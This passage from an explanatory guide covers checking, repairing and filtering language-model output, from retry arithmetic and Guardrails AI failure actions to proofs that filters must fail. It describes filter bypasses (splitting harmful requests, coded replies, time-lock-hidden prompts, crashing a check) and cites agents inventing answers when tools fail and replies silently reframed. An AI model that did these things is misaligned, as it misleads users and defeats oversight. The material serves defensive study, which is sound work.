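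Human ratings avoid that problem but take much more work. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) describes 16,600 sentence pairs from the CLEF task, each made up of an original and a version rewritten by one of 20 systems, across nine languages. Native speakers judged whether each rewrite was fluent and kept the meaning, and which of the two sentences was more toxic. For the toxicity question, the sentences appeared in random order so that raters could not assume the second was less toxic.

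### Why a rewrite needs a new check

Rewriting text to remove harmful words can introduce mistakes, so the rewrite needs checking for these as well as for any harmful words that remain.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives Ann this correct answer:

```
Take one 200 mg ibuprofen tablet up to three times a day, with food.
Do not take it if you are allergic to aspirin.
```

The pharmacy has a filter that masks quantities of medicine, because it does not want the chatbot to help anyone take an overdose. The filter turns the first line into:

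```
Take one [removed] ibuprofen tablet up to three times a day, with food.
```

The line still reads like an instruction. If Ann has 800 mg tablets left from an old prescription, she may take four times the intended dose. The filter has made an overdose more likely, and an output classifier will probably pass the edited line because nothing in it looks dangerous.

Asking a second model to tidy the text could make things worse. It might produce "Take one ibuprofen tablet up to three times a day, with food." This version leaves out the warning about aspirin and removes the gap, so Ann has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

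Other faults call for different checks:

| Fault | Example | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing warning | The sentence about aspirin has gone | Compare the text with a list of required warnings |
| Reversed negation | "Take it if you are allergic to aspirin." | Compare each instruction with the medicine's leaflet |
| False addition | "Ibuprofen is safe for everyone." | Look for support in the leaflet |
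| Broken format | `"dose_mg": [removed]` | Parse the record again |

A parser catches the broken record immediately, but if the filter wrote a zero instead, only a range check would reveal the problem.

A similarity score is poor at catching a reversed negation, because the original and the reversed version share nearly all their words, as the two sentences about the cable guarantee do.

A safer method for the pharmacy is to extract the dose, frequency and warnings before cleaning the text, and require all of them to appear in the final version. If the policy forbids giving the dose, the program should remove the whole instruction and tell Ann to ask a pharmacist. The pharmacy could also exempt text copied from the official leaflet, since a filter for invented or dangerous doses doesn't need to change approved ones.

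### Rewriting without telling the reader

A program can rewrite a reply and deliver it as if it were the original. People disagree about whether this is acceptable.

The case for silent rewriting is that it saves useful content. If a chatbot explains how to descale a kettle and adds an insult, deleting the insult keeps the explanation, which the customer would lose if the whole reply were blocked. Telling the customer about the deletion would mostly cause confusion. Lek and colleagues make a similar argument for prompts, suggesting that rewriting could help systems offer safer alternatives instead of only blocking requests. They also warn that people could get around a filter if they knew which words triggered it, which is a reason not to reveal every edit.

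The argument against rewriting is that readers may not realise the reply answers a different question. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, treat such replies as a form of refusal. They studied how models avoid sensitive political topics and wrote a guide for a judge model to label replies. The fourth of its 12 refusal categories, "Reframing/Sanitization", covers replies that seem to comply but avoid the substance of the request.

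In one of the guide's examples, a user asks how to manipulate vulnerable people into financial scams and gets an academic account of the psychology of persuasion. In another, a user asks for propaganda blaming Chinese political campaigns for famines and purges. The reply covers administrative procedures and data collection but omits the deaths.

This is only a definition, so it doesn't show how often reframing occurs or how many readers it misleads. It also covers rather different cases. Few people would object to giving a would-be fraudster a less useful answer. The second reply is more troubling, because a reader interested in the history could conclude that nobody died.

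García-Ferrero and colleagues have a separate category for replies that openly decline a request and then offer an alternative. They count these as refusals too, but the user knows the request was declined and can look elsewhere. Changing the world-ending prompt into a question about the universe would be much less objectionable if the user saw the new question before the answer.

Silent rewriting does the most harm when the text reports what somebody else said or did. Suppose a customer threatens to come to a delivery driver's house, and the shop's model summarises the message for the staff. A rewriter trained to remove hostility might change "The customer threatened the driver" to "The customer was unhappy with the driver", so the driver wouldn't learn about the threat. Removing the abusive wording would have been fine if the summary still mentioned the threat.

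The objections therefore apply mainly to rewrites that change the question or the account of events. A system can delete the model's own insult without telling the user, because the deletion changes neither of these. In the other cases, a notice such as "This answer leaves out the dose" keeps most of the useful content and gives an attacker very little help.

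## What to do when a check fails

When an output fails a check, the program has six main options. It can block the output, repair it by a fixed rule, redact part of it, ask the model again, pass the case to a person, or deliver the output anyway and log the failure. The right choice depends on what went wrong. For example, repair is worthwhile for a stray comma but not for a threat to a customer.

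### The failure actions of Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI is an open-source Python package for checking model output. A developer attaches checks, called validators, and chooses an action for each one to take on failure. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* illustrates the actions with a validator that forbids two swear words and a model that replies "damn you!":

| Action | What the package does | Result for "damn you!" |
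|---|---|---|
| EXCEPTION | Raises an error for the surrounding program to handle | An error |
| REFRAIN | Withholds the whole output | Nothing |
| FILTER | Withholds only the field that failed | Nothing |
| FIX | Applies the validator's own repair | "you!" |
| REASK | Sends the model an error message and asks for a new output | A new reply |
| FIX_REASK | Repairs the output, checks it again, and asks the model only if it still fails | "you!" |
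| NOOP | Delivers the output and logs the failure | "damn you!" |

Developers can also supply their own function. They would use one to pass a case to a person, since the package has no built-in action for that.

FIX and FIX_REASK give the same result here, but they can differ. The example validator deletes each forbidden word in a single pass, so it turns "dadamnmn" into "damn". FIX returns "damn", while FIX_REASK checks it, finds the forbidden word and prompts the model for a new reply.

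The example also has a small bug that matters for REASK. The validator deletes the swear word before it writes the error message, so the model would receive a message that "you!" contains toxic language. The documentation shows the message with the original text, which is evidently the intended behaviour.

In another example from Guardrails AI, a validator for personal details uses FIX to replace a name with `<PERSON>`, and the package then reports that validation passed. A developer who counted those passes would conclude that the model never reveals names. The label would also disappear on a web page, like the `<gift>` in Ann's note, unless the program encoded the label first.

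According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the package logs every failure, whatever action it takes in response. The same page recommends raising exceptions in complex applications, so that the surrounding program can handle different failures differently. For example, a shop could repair a faulty date automatically but send a faulty payment to its staff.

A check can also crash before it returns a result. By default, Mend's guardrail software then lets the request continue and marks the check as not executed. A strict setting raises an error instead. The default keeps a chatbot running through a brief fault, but it also lets anyone who can crash the check bypass it.

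### What FINOS requires

*Model Output Filtering and Sanitisation*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires programs to check the format of model output and screen it for malicious patterns, sensitive data and inappropriate content before passing it on. Content that violates a policy must be "redacted, encoded or rejected".

This rules out NOOP for policy violations. REFRAIN and FILTER comply because they reject all or part of the output, and EXCEPTION complies if the program does not deliver the output anyway. REASK is not on the list, but it also complies if the program discards the failed output and validates the new one from the beginning. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes two of the permitted responses: blocking the content and replacing it with a preset message, or masking it.

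The rule lets the developer choose among the three responses, but they are not interchangeable. Encoding makes a script tag harmless on a web page but leaves a telephone number readable. Removing a stray comma is not one of the three responses, so the rule allows it only if a format error does not count as a policy violation.

### One reply through the loop

Suppose the shop also uses a model to arrange the collection of faulty goods. The courier's system needs a record with three fields:

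```
order_id    text, exactly five digits
reason      "damaged", "late" or "lost"
note        text for the driver, without telephone numbers
```

For Ann's kettle, the model returns this record inside a code fence:

```
{
  "order_id": "88213",
  "reason": "broken",
  "note": "Collect kettle from Ann Lee. Call 555 0134.",
}
```

JSON does not permit the comma after the last field, the schema does not permit "broken", and the courier should not receive Ann's number. The program follows the order of FIX_REASK and may ask the model at most twice:

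| Change | Checks afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Parse | Fail |
| Remove the code fence and the last comma | Parse, schema, telephone numbers | It parses, but the reason and the note fail |
| Replace the number with "[phone]" | Schema, telephone numbers | Only the reason fails |
| Ask the model for a new reason, and get "damaged" | Schema, telephone numbers, the shop's order records | Pass |

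When the program asks the model again, it sends the redacted record and an error message listing the three permitted reasons. It takes only the new reason from the answer and keeps the other fields as they were. If the program accepted a whole new record, the model could put the telephone number back or change the order number. The program then checks the combined record in full, because fields that are acceptable separately may be inconsistent with each other.

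The loop succeeds when one version of the record passes every check. If the second request also fails, the program stops and gives the case to a staff member, with the original reply, the error messages and the changes made so far. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a similar limit for tool calls. Its system checks the arguments before running a call and uses a structured error report to repair faulty ones. Once it has used up the task's fixed budget, it logs further errors without retrying.

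Some failures should end the retry loop immediately. If the model returned order number 88213 and that order belonged to another customer, asking again could lead the model to generate other numbers until one passed the check.

The log needs protection too. If it includes the original reply, it contains the telephone number that the program removed from the note.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are bad, and a check passes 20% of the bad ones and 95% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 outputs:

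| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 855 | 20 | 875 |
| Rejected | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 accepted outputs, 20 are bad, or about 2.3%. If the program asks again in the 125 rejected cases and each attempt is independent, the new outputs have the same mixture of good and bad, and the check makes mistakes at the same rates. More attempts therefore leave the percentage unchanged:

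| Attempts allowed | Good answers | Bad answers | No answer | Bad share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855.0 | 20.0 | 125.0 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 961.9 | 22.5 | 15.6 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 975.2 | 22.8 | 2.0 | 2.3% |

Retries are still useful because far fewer customers end up without an answer, but slightly more receive a bad one. That number would rise further if the program delivered the last attempt even when it failed the check, because 64% of rejected outputs are bad.

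A short formula gives the ratio of bad to good outputs among those accepted:

```
accepted bad / accepted good = (bad / good) × (pass rate of bad / pass rate of good)

(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.20 / 0.95) ≈ 0.023
```

The number of attempts does not appear in it. To lower the share of bad outputs, a developer has to improve the model or the check:

| Change | Bad share of accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
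| The model produces half as many bad outputs | 1.1% |
| The check passes 5% of bad outputs instead of 20% | 0.6% |
| A second check has the same pass rates but makes independent mistakes | 0.5% |
| The check passes every good output | 2.2% |

A second check also rejects more good outputs, so only 82% of first attempts pass both. Retries can make up for that loss.

Attempts are seldom independent in practice, because models often repeat a mistake, as they do with invented package names. In an extreme case, the model might always be wrong on 100 of the 1,000 requests and always right on the other 900. With one attempt, 2.3% of the accepted answers are again wrong, but this rises to 3.9% with two attempts and 5.1% with three. The easy requests pass almost at once, while each retry on a hard one gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. This assumes that the wrong answers differ enough for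 each to have a fresh chance of passing, since a fixed rule will reject the same text every time.

### Feeding the error back

Telling the model why its output failed makes the next attempt depend on the failed one. The new output may be better than a fresh attempt, because the model can correct a particular fault. But the 20 bad outputs that passed the check at the first attempt get no feedback, so even if every second attempt were perfect, 2.0% of the 1,000 answers would still be bad.

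An error message also shows the model what the check tests, and the model may satisfy the test without giving a correct answer. Cohere's *Validating Outputs*, a tutorial written with the Guardrails AI team, gives an example in which a model extracts a patient's symptoms from a doctor's note about a rash on the face and hair. The schema permits "Head", "Face", "Neck" or "Chest" as the affected area, but the model writes "Face & Head". Guardrails AI sends the model an error message listing the permitted values, and the model changes its answer to "Face".

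The new record satisfies the schema but is less complete than the rejected one. The model could have kept both areas by listing the symptom twice, which the schema allows, but the error message did not mention this. A message such as "use a separate entry for each area" might have preserved the information.

If error messages raised the share of bad second attempts that pass the check from 20% to 60%, and the model still got 10% wrong, the share of bad outputs after two attempts would be 2.8% instead of 2.3%.

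Experiments with agents, models that use other programs to carry out tasks, suggest that feedback still often helps. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made tools fail while four agents worked on 30 tasks. They added a monitor that compared the agents' claims with the tools' actual output and sent corrections instead of just blocking the agent. Correct recoveries rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident but invented answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The improvement is substantial, but the agents still failed to recover correctly in more than four out of ten runs.

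*Gecko* (2026) examines 47 tasks that a model failed without feedback and completed with it. The feedback corrected wrong tools, wrong arguments and incomplete plans, so the improvement did not come merely from extra attempts. Because the sample includes only successes, it does not show how often feedback makes an answer worse.

### Strict rejection or tolerant repair

Engineers disagree about how much a program should repair an output before rejecting it. The dispute is older than language models. Many early internet programs followed Postel's law: "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept".

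Gupta's *Prompting vs JSON Mode vs Function Calling vs Constrained Generation vs SAP* applies the rule to model output. Gupta's company makes BAML, a programming language whose parser looks for the smallest edit that makes a reply fit its schema. The parser can add missing quotation marks and brackets, delete comments, and ignore text around a record. Gupta objects to asking a model to remove a comma, because this adds delay and cost without a fixed limit and ordinary software can remove it.

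In the company's test on 1,000 tool-calling tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the tolerant parser and 87.4% with its built-in method, while GPT-4o mini scored 92.4% and 19.8%. These are a vendor's results for models from about 2024, and a score as low as 19.8% may partly reflect the test's setup. BAML's documentation still cites Postel's law.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) gives evidence for repairing failed outputs. On a tool-calling test, better prompts alone raised the score by 5.8 percentage points, while better prompts combined with fixed repair rules raised it by 14.2. One rule renames the argument `expression` to `math_expression`, the name the function expects.

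Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue for strictness in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, a document of the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical design. They say that when programs silently accept faulty messages, the people responsible never learn of the fault, and everyone else eventually has to accommodate it. For example, some web servers dropped a connection if the opening message ended with an empty field. So many sites used these servers that other programs had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug.

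Thomson and Schinazi therefore recommend returning an explicit error message to whoever sent the faulty input. They allow exceptions, such as HTML that people write by hand and equipment that nobody can update. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous", because some engineers doubted that the advice applied in every situation.

The argument applies only partly to language models. Rejecting a reply normally has no lasting effect on the model, but a developer who sees the errors can change the prompt or the schema. If a program silently repairs everything, the developer may not notice that a model update has doubled the number of broken records. Logging each repair largely solves this problem while still letting the program tolerate faulty output.

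Logging a repair does not make it correct, though. A comma after the last field has only one sensible meaning, but Gupta's parser also completes partial records and removes unexpected fields. Suppose a refund record ends with the amount in cents, and a length limit cuts `4500` to `45`. Adding the missing bracket gives a valid record for a refund of 45 cents. If the model adds a field called `needs_review`, removing it discards a warning.

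A program can reasonably repair faulty output that has only one plausible reading and reject the rest, especially when money is involved. It can be more tolerant with output such as suggested tags for a blog post, where a wrong guess does little harm.

### Silent changes to tool calls

Removing a tag from displayed text usually affects only its formatting, but changing an argument in a tool call changes what another program does, and often nobody sees the argument. Suppose the shop's model calls a messaging tool with Ann's number, 555 0134, and a redaction filter replaces it with a realistic stand-in, 555 0178. The message goes to a stranger, the tool returns a success status, and Ann gets a reply from the model confirming that it has texted her.

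laravel-ai-guardrails' *Control C — Output Handler*, the documentation of a package for web applications, makes this distinction. The package cleans text for display but by default leaves tool calls alone, because rewriting them "could corrupt a legitimate call". Developers can turn on cleaning for calls that their application displays or logs. The package also has a monitor mode, which records what it would have changed and delivers the original, so developers can look for mistakes before they enforce the rules.

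*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured the effect of a single wrong argument in a tool call. Each model did the same task twice, and in one run the test software changed an argument of the first tool call to another valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where the altered run executed its calls without errors, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

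The models rarely recovered. In 157 of the 286 pairs where a right answer became wrong, the model never repeated the call with the correct argument. Most of the models were fairly old, and their instructions did not list the argument names, so current models may do better, but they would still have to detect that a plausible weather report was for the wrong city.

Such changes also happen by accident. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell commands from real programming sessions on Windows. A command passes through several programs before it runs, and any of them can alter it. The Bash tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, changed 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong command ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time.

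Feedback helps only if it identifies the real fault, and visible errors could mislead the models too. Of 426 commands that failed because a program could not parse them, 306 had been correct when the model wrote them. The error messages listed the model's text as the cause, so a model that followed them would rewrite a correct command.

Yang and colleagues' software keeps the call intact by sending the command through a route that the intermediate programs do not reinterpret, such as a file. If no such route exists, it refuses the call and tells the model what did not run and why. On their benchmark, this recovered 79.2% of the failures that involved an altered call.

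Renaming `expression` to `math_expression` is much less risky than changing a telephone number, because it doesn't change the value and the model could only have meant one argument. If a program has to change a value, it should report the change in the tool's result. The model can then correct the call or at least describe accurately what happened.

### What a check can tell from part of a reply

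Most chat windows display a reply while the model is still writing it. A check that runs then can only use the text written so far. It can detect that a JSON record has already broken the schema, but it can't confirm that the record is complete. Later words can also change the meaning of a claim, as when "The guarantee covers the cable" continues with "only in the first year".

A check for harmful content can look for harm already in the reply or predict whether harm will follow. A reply that starts "To open your neighbour's lock, first" contains no instructions yet, but the next words probably will.

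Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a model called StreamGuard to make such predictions. For each partial reply in the training data, they had other models write 16 possible continuations. A classifier scored each completed text from 0 to 1, and the average became the target:

```
future risk = (score 1 + score 2 + ... + score 16) / 16
```

A reply that so far contains only the word "The" gets a low score because most continuations are harmless, even if the reply later becomes harmful.

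StreamGuard, which tries to predict harm, was tested on 813 harmful replies in which annotators had marked where the harm began. It flagged 92.6% of them by the end of the marked passage, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. A comparable model that looks for harm already present flagged 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of a set of harmless replies with alarming vocabulary. At least in this test, prediction caught more harmful replies without flagging noticeably more harmless ones.

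### Holding text back or stopping midway

A program can hold each piece of text until it passes a check, or display the text at once and stop the reply if a check fails. Amazon's cloud service offers both options, as AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains. In synchronous mode, the reader waits while the service checks each piece. In asynchronous mode, the reader sees each piece immediately, and the service blocks only what comes after a detected violation. This mode also cannot mask sensitive details.

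AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. Larger pieces of text need fewer checks but make the reader wait longer for each piece. Small pieces can split a telephone number, so the program should keep enough of the previous text to recognise the number and hold back any ending that could be the start of one.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a monitor that scores each token and stops the reply once it has flagged a set number of them. On average, it needed only the first 18% of a harmful reply. In a 500-token reply, the reader could already have seen about 90 tokens by then.

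The monitor stops a reply once it has flagged a set number of tokens. When the researchers raised that number from one to ten, the share of stopped replies that were actually harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful replies that the monitor caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low number for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where needless interruptions are a bigger problem.

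*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the reader each sentence only after a classifier has passed it. The classifier checks each sentence while the model writes the next, so the check adds little delay as long as it takes less time than the writing.

They estimated the delay by replaying stored replies, which had an average of 160 tokens in 16 pieces. Each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model paused for every check, the total delay would be:

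```
16 × 36 ms = 576 ms
```

When the classifier checks each piece while the model writes the next, only the last check adds to the total time, so the delay is 36 milliseconds. The delay stays the same at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, at which the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token piece. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes slightly faster than the classifier can check, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

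These figures measure the time until the whole reply is ready. The check still delays the first words, because the reader has to wait for a complete sentence. At 20 tokens per second, a ten-token sentence takes half a second.

Averaged over five test sets, the system detected 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences, but it also wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones at some point. That would be a high rate for an ordinary chatbot, although the test sets contain many more sensitive conversations than normal traffic. Repeated checking adds to the false alarms because each check is another chance for one. If a check wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless pieces and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt almost 8% of harmless 16-piece replies.

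### Text already on the screen

A program can delete a sentence from the chat window, but the reader may already have read or copied it. Deleting an image is also too late if the browser has already fetched it and leaked data, as in SearchLeak. Of the Guardrails AI actions listed earlier, only NOOP and EXCEPTION work on streamed replies, presumably because FIX, FILTER, REFRAIN and REASK must withhold or replace text before the reader sees it.

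Stopping a reply midway can make a harmless beginning dangerous. If a pharmacy's chatbot gives the dose of ibuprofen and then stops, the customer never sees the warning about aspirin that was to follow. The program should clearly mark the reply as incomplete, and a pharmacy would do better to check the whole answer before showing any of it.

An application rarely has a good reason to pass partial output to another program. It should run a tool call only after the complete call has passed its checks, because an action such as a payment is much harder to undo than text shown to a user.

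## What checking and cleaning cannot guarantee

A program can enforce some requirements exactly, but it can only estimate whether an output meets others. For example, it can check whether the brackets in a formula balance by adding one to a count at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. The formula passes if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. This gives the right answer for formulas of any length.

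Whether a text helps someone do harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. None of this is in the text, so a program can only estimate the risk.

| Requirement | Can a program enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|
| The output contains only the digits 0 to 9 | Yes |
| The record fits the schema | Yes |
| A customer's name cannot change a database command | Yes, with a parameterised query |
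| A piece of code never deletes a file | Not for every possible program, unless it also rejects some safe ones |
| A reply does not help anyone do harm | No, it can only estimate this |

Even an exact check can have bugs, and it protects the destination only if the check and the destination parse the text in the same way. Researchers have tried to prove that no engineering can make the checks in the last two rows fully reliable.

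### Programs that no check can always judge

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give three arguments against relying on filters that judge what an output means. The first is about code and has three premises:

1. The policy forbids programs because of what they do, not how they are written.
2. Some programs break the policy and others do not.
3. Programs may use unlimited time and memory.

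Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, implies that no algorithm can give the right verdict on every program. To see why, suppose a check could always tell whether a program would ever delete a file. If we add a line that deletes a file to the end of a program that otherwise deletes nothing, the new program deletes a file exactly when the original finishes. The check would then reveal whether the original finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case.

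The argument covers filters on both prompts and outputs, however much computing power they have. But Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. They add that judging a program's behaviour is still hard in practice, and give virus detection as an example.

The theorem also allows a check that makes only one kind of mistake. For example, a program can reject any code that uses a command outside a short list of commands that cannot delete files. It will reject a lot of harmless code, but it will never accept code that deletes a file.

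### Replies that might be in code

The second argument applies to any text, and it holds even when texts have a maximum length. Its premises are:

1. If a text is unacceptable, a coded version is also unacceptable for a reader who can decode it.
2. The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
3. The filter reads only the output and does not know which code the user has in mind.

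Suppose the filter receives the sentence "Your kettle ships today." Some cipher would turn a dangerous text into this sentence, and the filter cannot rule out that the model used that cipher. By the first premise, the filter should reject the sentence. The same reasoning applies to every other harmless sentence, so the filter has to reject everything or accept everything.

The proof is valid, but it uses a very strict standard, under which a filter must reject any text that could conceivably be in code. A user would normally have to know a dangerous text already to devise a code that turns it into a particular harmless sentence. Codes that work for texts the user doesn't know tend to produce strange output, which a filter can reject for being strange.

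In *Position*, the published version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that this proof does not cover filters that also read the user's prompt. Anthropic's exchange classifier is one such filter. Glukhov and colleagues also say that demanding complete verifiability may be "overly conservative", because attackers may not be able to find or use the rare cases that make a problem undecidable.

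### Harmless replies that add up

The third argument does not depend on codes or on how good the filter is. A harmful whole *w* can consist of acceptable pieces *e* that a user puts together according to a plan *S*:

```
w = S(e1, e2, ..., en)
```

A filter that judges each answer separately can miss the harm that several answers make possible together. Suppose a thief asks the shop's chatbot, in separate conversations, which days the courier delivers to Mill Street, where the driver leaves parcels when nobody is home, and which boxes contain cameras. Honest customers or warehouse staff might ask any of these questions, so nothing in a single answer would justify blocking it. But the thief can combine the three answers to work out when and where to steal a camera.

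A user can get past any filter that judges one output at a time, even one that makes no mistakes, by splitting a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless. The user must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, which is easy for a parcel thief but much harder for an amateur who wants to make a weapon. A service can catch some cases by checking all of a user's conversations together, but the user may spread the requests across several accounts or use another company's model.

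Even if a filter permits only two different replies, each reply can carry one bit of information. If the model follows instructions about which one to give, enough replies could carry any text. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 replies.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring how much a set of replies helps someone, instead of asking whether each reply is acceptable. If *p_before* and *p_after* are the probabilities that a person gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after reading the replies, then:

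```
leak = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)
```

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leak of 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leak is only 0.02, because the person is still almost certain to get the answer wrong.

If each reply leaks at most ε on average, then *k* replies leak at most *k* × ε, plus a term for how far the replies depend on each other. Leaving that term aside, a service that wants to keep the total below 1 over 100 questions can allow 0.01 for each. One way to do this is to give the real reply only some of the time and an empty one otherwise:

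```
chance of a real reply = permitted leak / largest possible leak
                       = 0.01 / 0.5
                       = 2%
```

However, honest users also get an empty reply 98% of the time on questions the service treats this way. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method with such a guarantee limits how useful the replies can be. The result is more convincing as an account of this trade-off than as a practical defence, because nobody can calculate the largest possible leak for a real service. That would require knowing everything an attacker might already believe.

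### Messages that take too long to unlock

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their argument on cryptography. They use time-lock puzzles, which anyone can solve but only after a set amount of computation. In the standard puzzle, the solver has to square a number *r* many times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

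```
solution = r^(2^t) mod n
```

Here *t* is the number of squarings, and *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do not help. The person who made the puzzle knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. With *n* = 3 × 11 = 33, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5:

```
solver     2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 31 → 4
maker      (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20
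           2^5 = 32, and 32 mod 20 = 12
           2^12 mod 33 = 4
```

Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings, so the shortcut saves a great deal of time.

The main theorem is about filters on prompts. It assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot use the model's internal workings, that harmless prompts vary widely, and that secure time-lock puzzles exist. Under these assumptions, there is a model for which someone can write harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones, because only the model has enough time to unlock the request hidden in the prompt.

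A second theorem, about output filters, assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem, explains that this assumption is necessary because a filter that could compute the measure would use it to block harmful outputs.

Then, by the theorem, every model has a counterpart of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs. A filter counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's, which includes filters with more computing power than the model.

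Another result, about cleaning, relies on watermarks, which are hidden signals in a text that show which model wrote it. If a watermark survives a certain set of edits, then for some model and some set of prompts, harmful requests survive every efficient filter limited to those edits. The result does not apply to a filter that may delete the whole text.

### Which systems the cryptographic proofs cover

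Both main theorems show that some model defeats the filter, not that every model does. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may be contrived, but point out that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further and says that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology, but the theorems do not establish this.

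The theorem about prompts also covers only filters that are much faster than the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model runs in time *t* and the filter in time *t* to the power ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a million steps, the filter could take only a thousand. The theorem would then not cover a filter that took 10,000 steps, even though that is only a hundredth of the model's work.

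The proofs also don't cover activation probes, because probes use the model's internal calculations. The theorems therefore leave open whether probes are reliable.

The output theorem has another weakness as a guide to practice. Its proof hides the harm from every efficient filter by using a puzzle that takes exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to run. Anyone who wanted to use the hidden text would also have to solve the puzzle. The theorem therefore applies poorly to someone trying to get a dangerous recipe from a chatbot. It applies better to harm that appears only when people act on an output, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

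In the published version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) point out that their argument, unlike the one about coded replies, does not require the user and the model to share a secret that the filter lacks. They also conclude that resources for safety must at least match those for capability. This is a reasonable policy to argue for, but the theorems show only that a filter with far fewer resources can fail.

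There is some evidence that the difference in computing power matters in practice. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment, inspired by the proof, in which the filters of several commercial chatbots missed disguised requests that the models could interpret.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested whether more filtering would eventually remove all harmful outputs. They applied several kinds of filter to a range of models and gradually increased the number of queries each filter could make. The rate of harmful outputs fell at first but levelled off above zero for every model and filter.

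Their theoretical explanation is that safety training usually makes harmful outputs less likely without making them impossible. This is plausible, but the remaining probability could be as small as one in a trillion. The experiment is weak evidence for a permanent minimum rate of harmful outputs because it identified them by keywords. A harmless reply containing one of those words could count as harmful however good the filter was.

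### What a worst-case result leaves open

A proof that a filter must fail on some outputs does not establish how often it will fail. Virus scanners cannot classify every possible program correctly, but they stop a lot of malware. The low rate of successful attacks in Anthropic's tests is similarly consistent with these theorems.

A filter's average error rate matters most when errors arise by accident, as when a model misreads an invoice. If attackers choose the prompts, they will look for cases the filter misses, so a low average is less reassuring.

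Filters can still make attacks more expensive. Repeated attempts favour an attacker who needs only one success, but they work against one who needs many separate replies. Suppose a filter flags 3% of the questions in such an attack, with independent results. The chance of getting through 100 questions without a flag is:

```
0.97^100 ≈ 0.05
```

If all the questions came from one account, a service that investigates flagged accounts would therefore have a 95% chance of noticing the attack. Limiting the number of questions would also greatly slow an attack that needs 8,000 replies.

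Restricting the possible outputs avoids some of the arguments altogether. Glukhov and colleagues suggest a small set of approved templates with gaps for details. An e-mail assistant might summarise a stranger's message by choosing this one:

```
[Sender] requests a meeting on [date] at [time].
```

A person can read every template in advance, and a program can check that the date field contains a date. If there are 50 templates, the choice between them carries at most 5.6 bits, far too little to hold a time-lock puzzle. A gap for free text, such as the topic of the meeting, would bring back the original problem.

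Templates don't fully prevent harm from building up over several replies. Fifty templates allow 125,000 sequences of three replies, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Templates also make the assistant much less useful, so they could be reasonable for a shop's delivery updates but not for a writing assistant.

### When layers miss the same cases

Developers often use several checks in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful outputs. The share that gets past both is:

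```
both miss = share the first misses × share of those the second also misses

independent misses     10% × 10%  = 1%
same cases missed      10% × 100% = 10%
```

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks gives their combined miss rate only if the misses are independent. If both checks miss exactly the same outputs, the second adds no protection.

Real checks usually fall somewhere between the two. Suppose 5% of harmful outputs are so unusual that every check misses them, and each check independently misses enough of the rest to bring its own miss rate to 10%:

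| Number of checks | Independent misses | 5% that every check misses | Same cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
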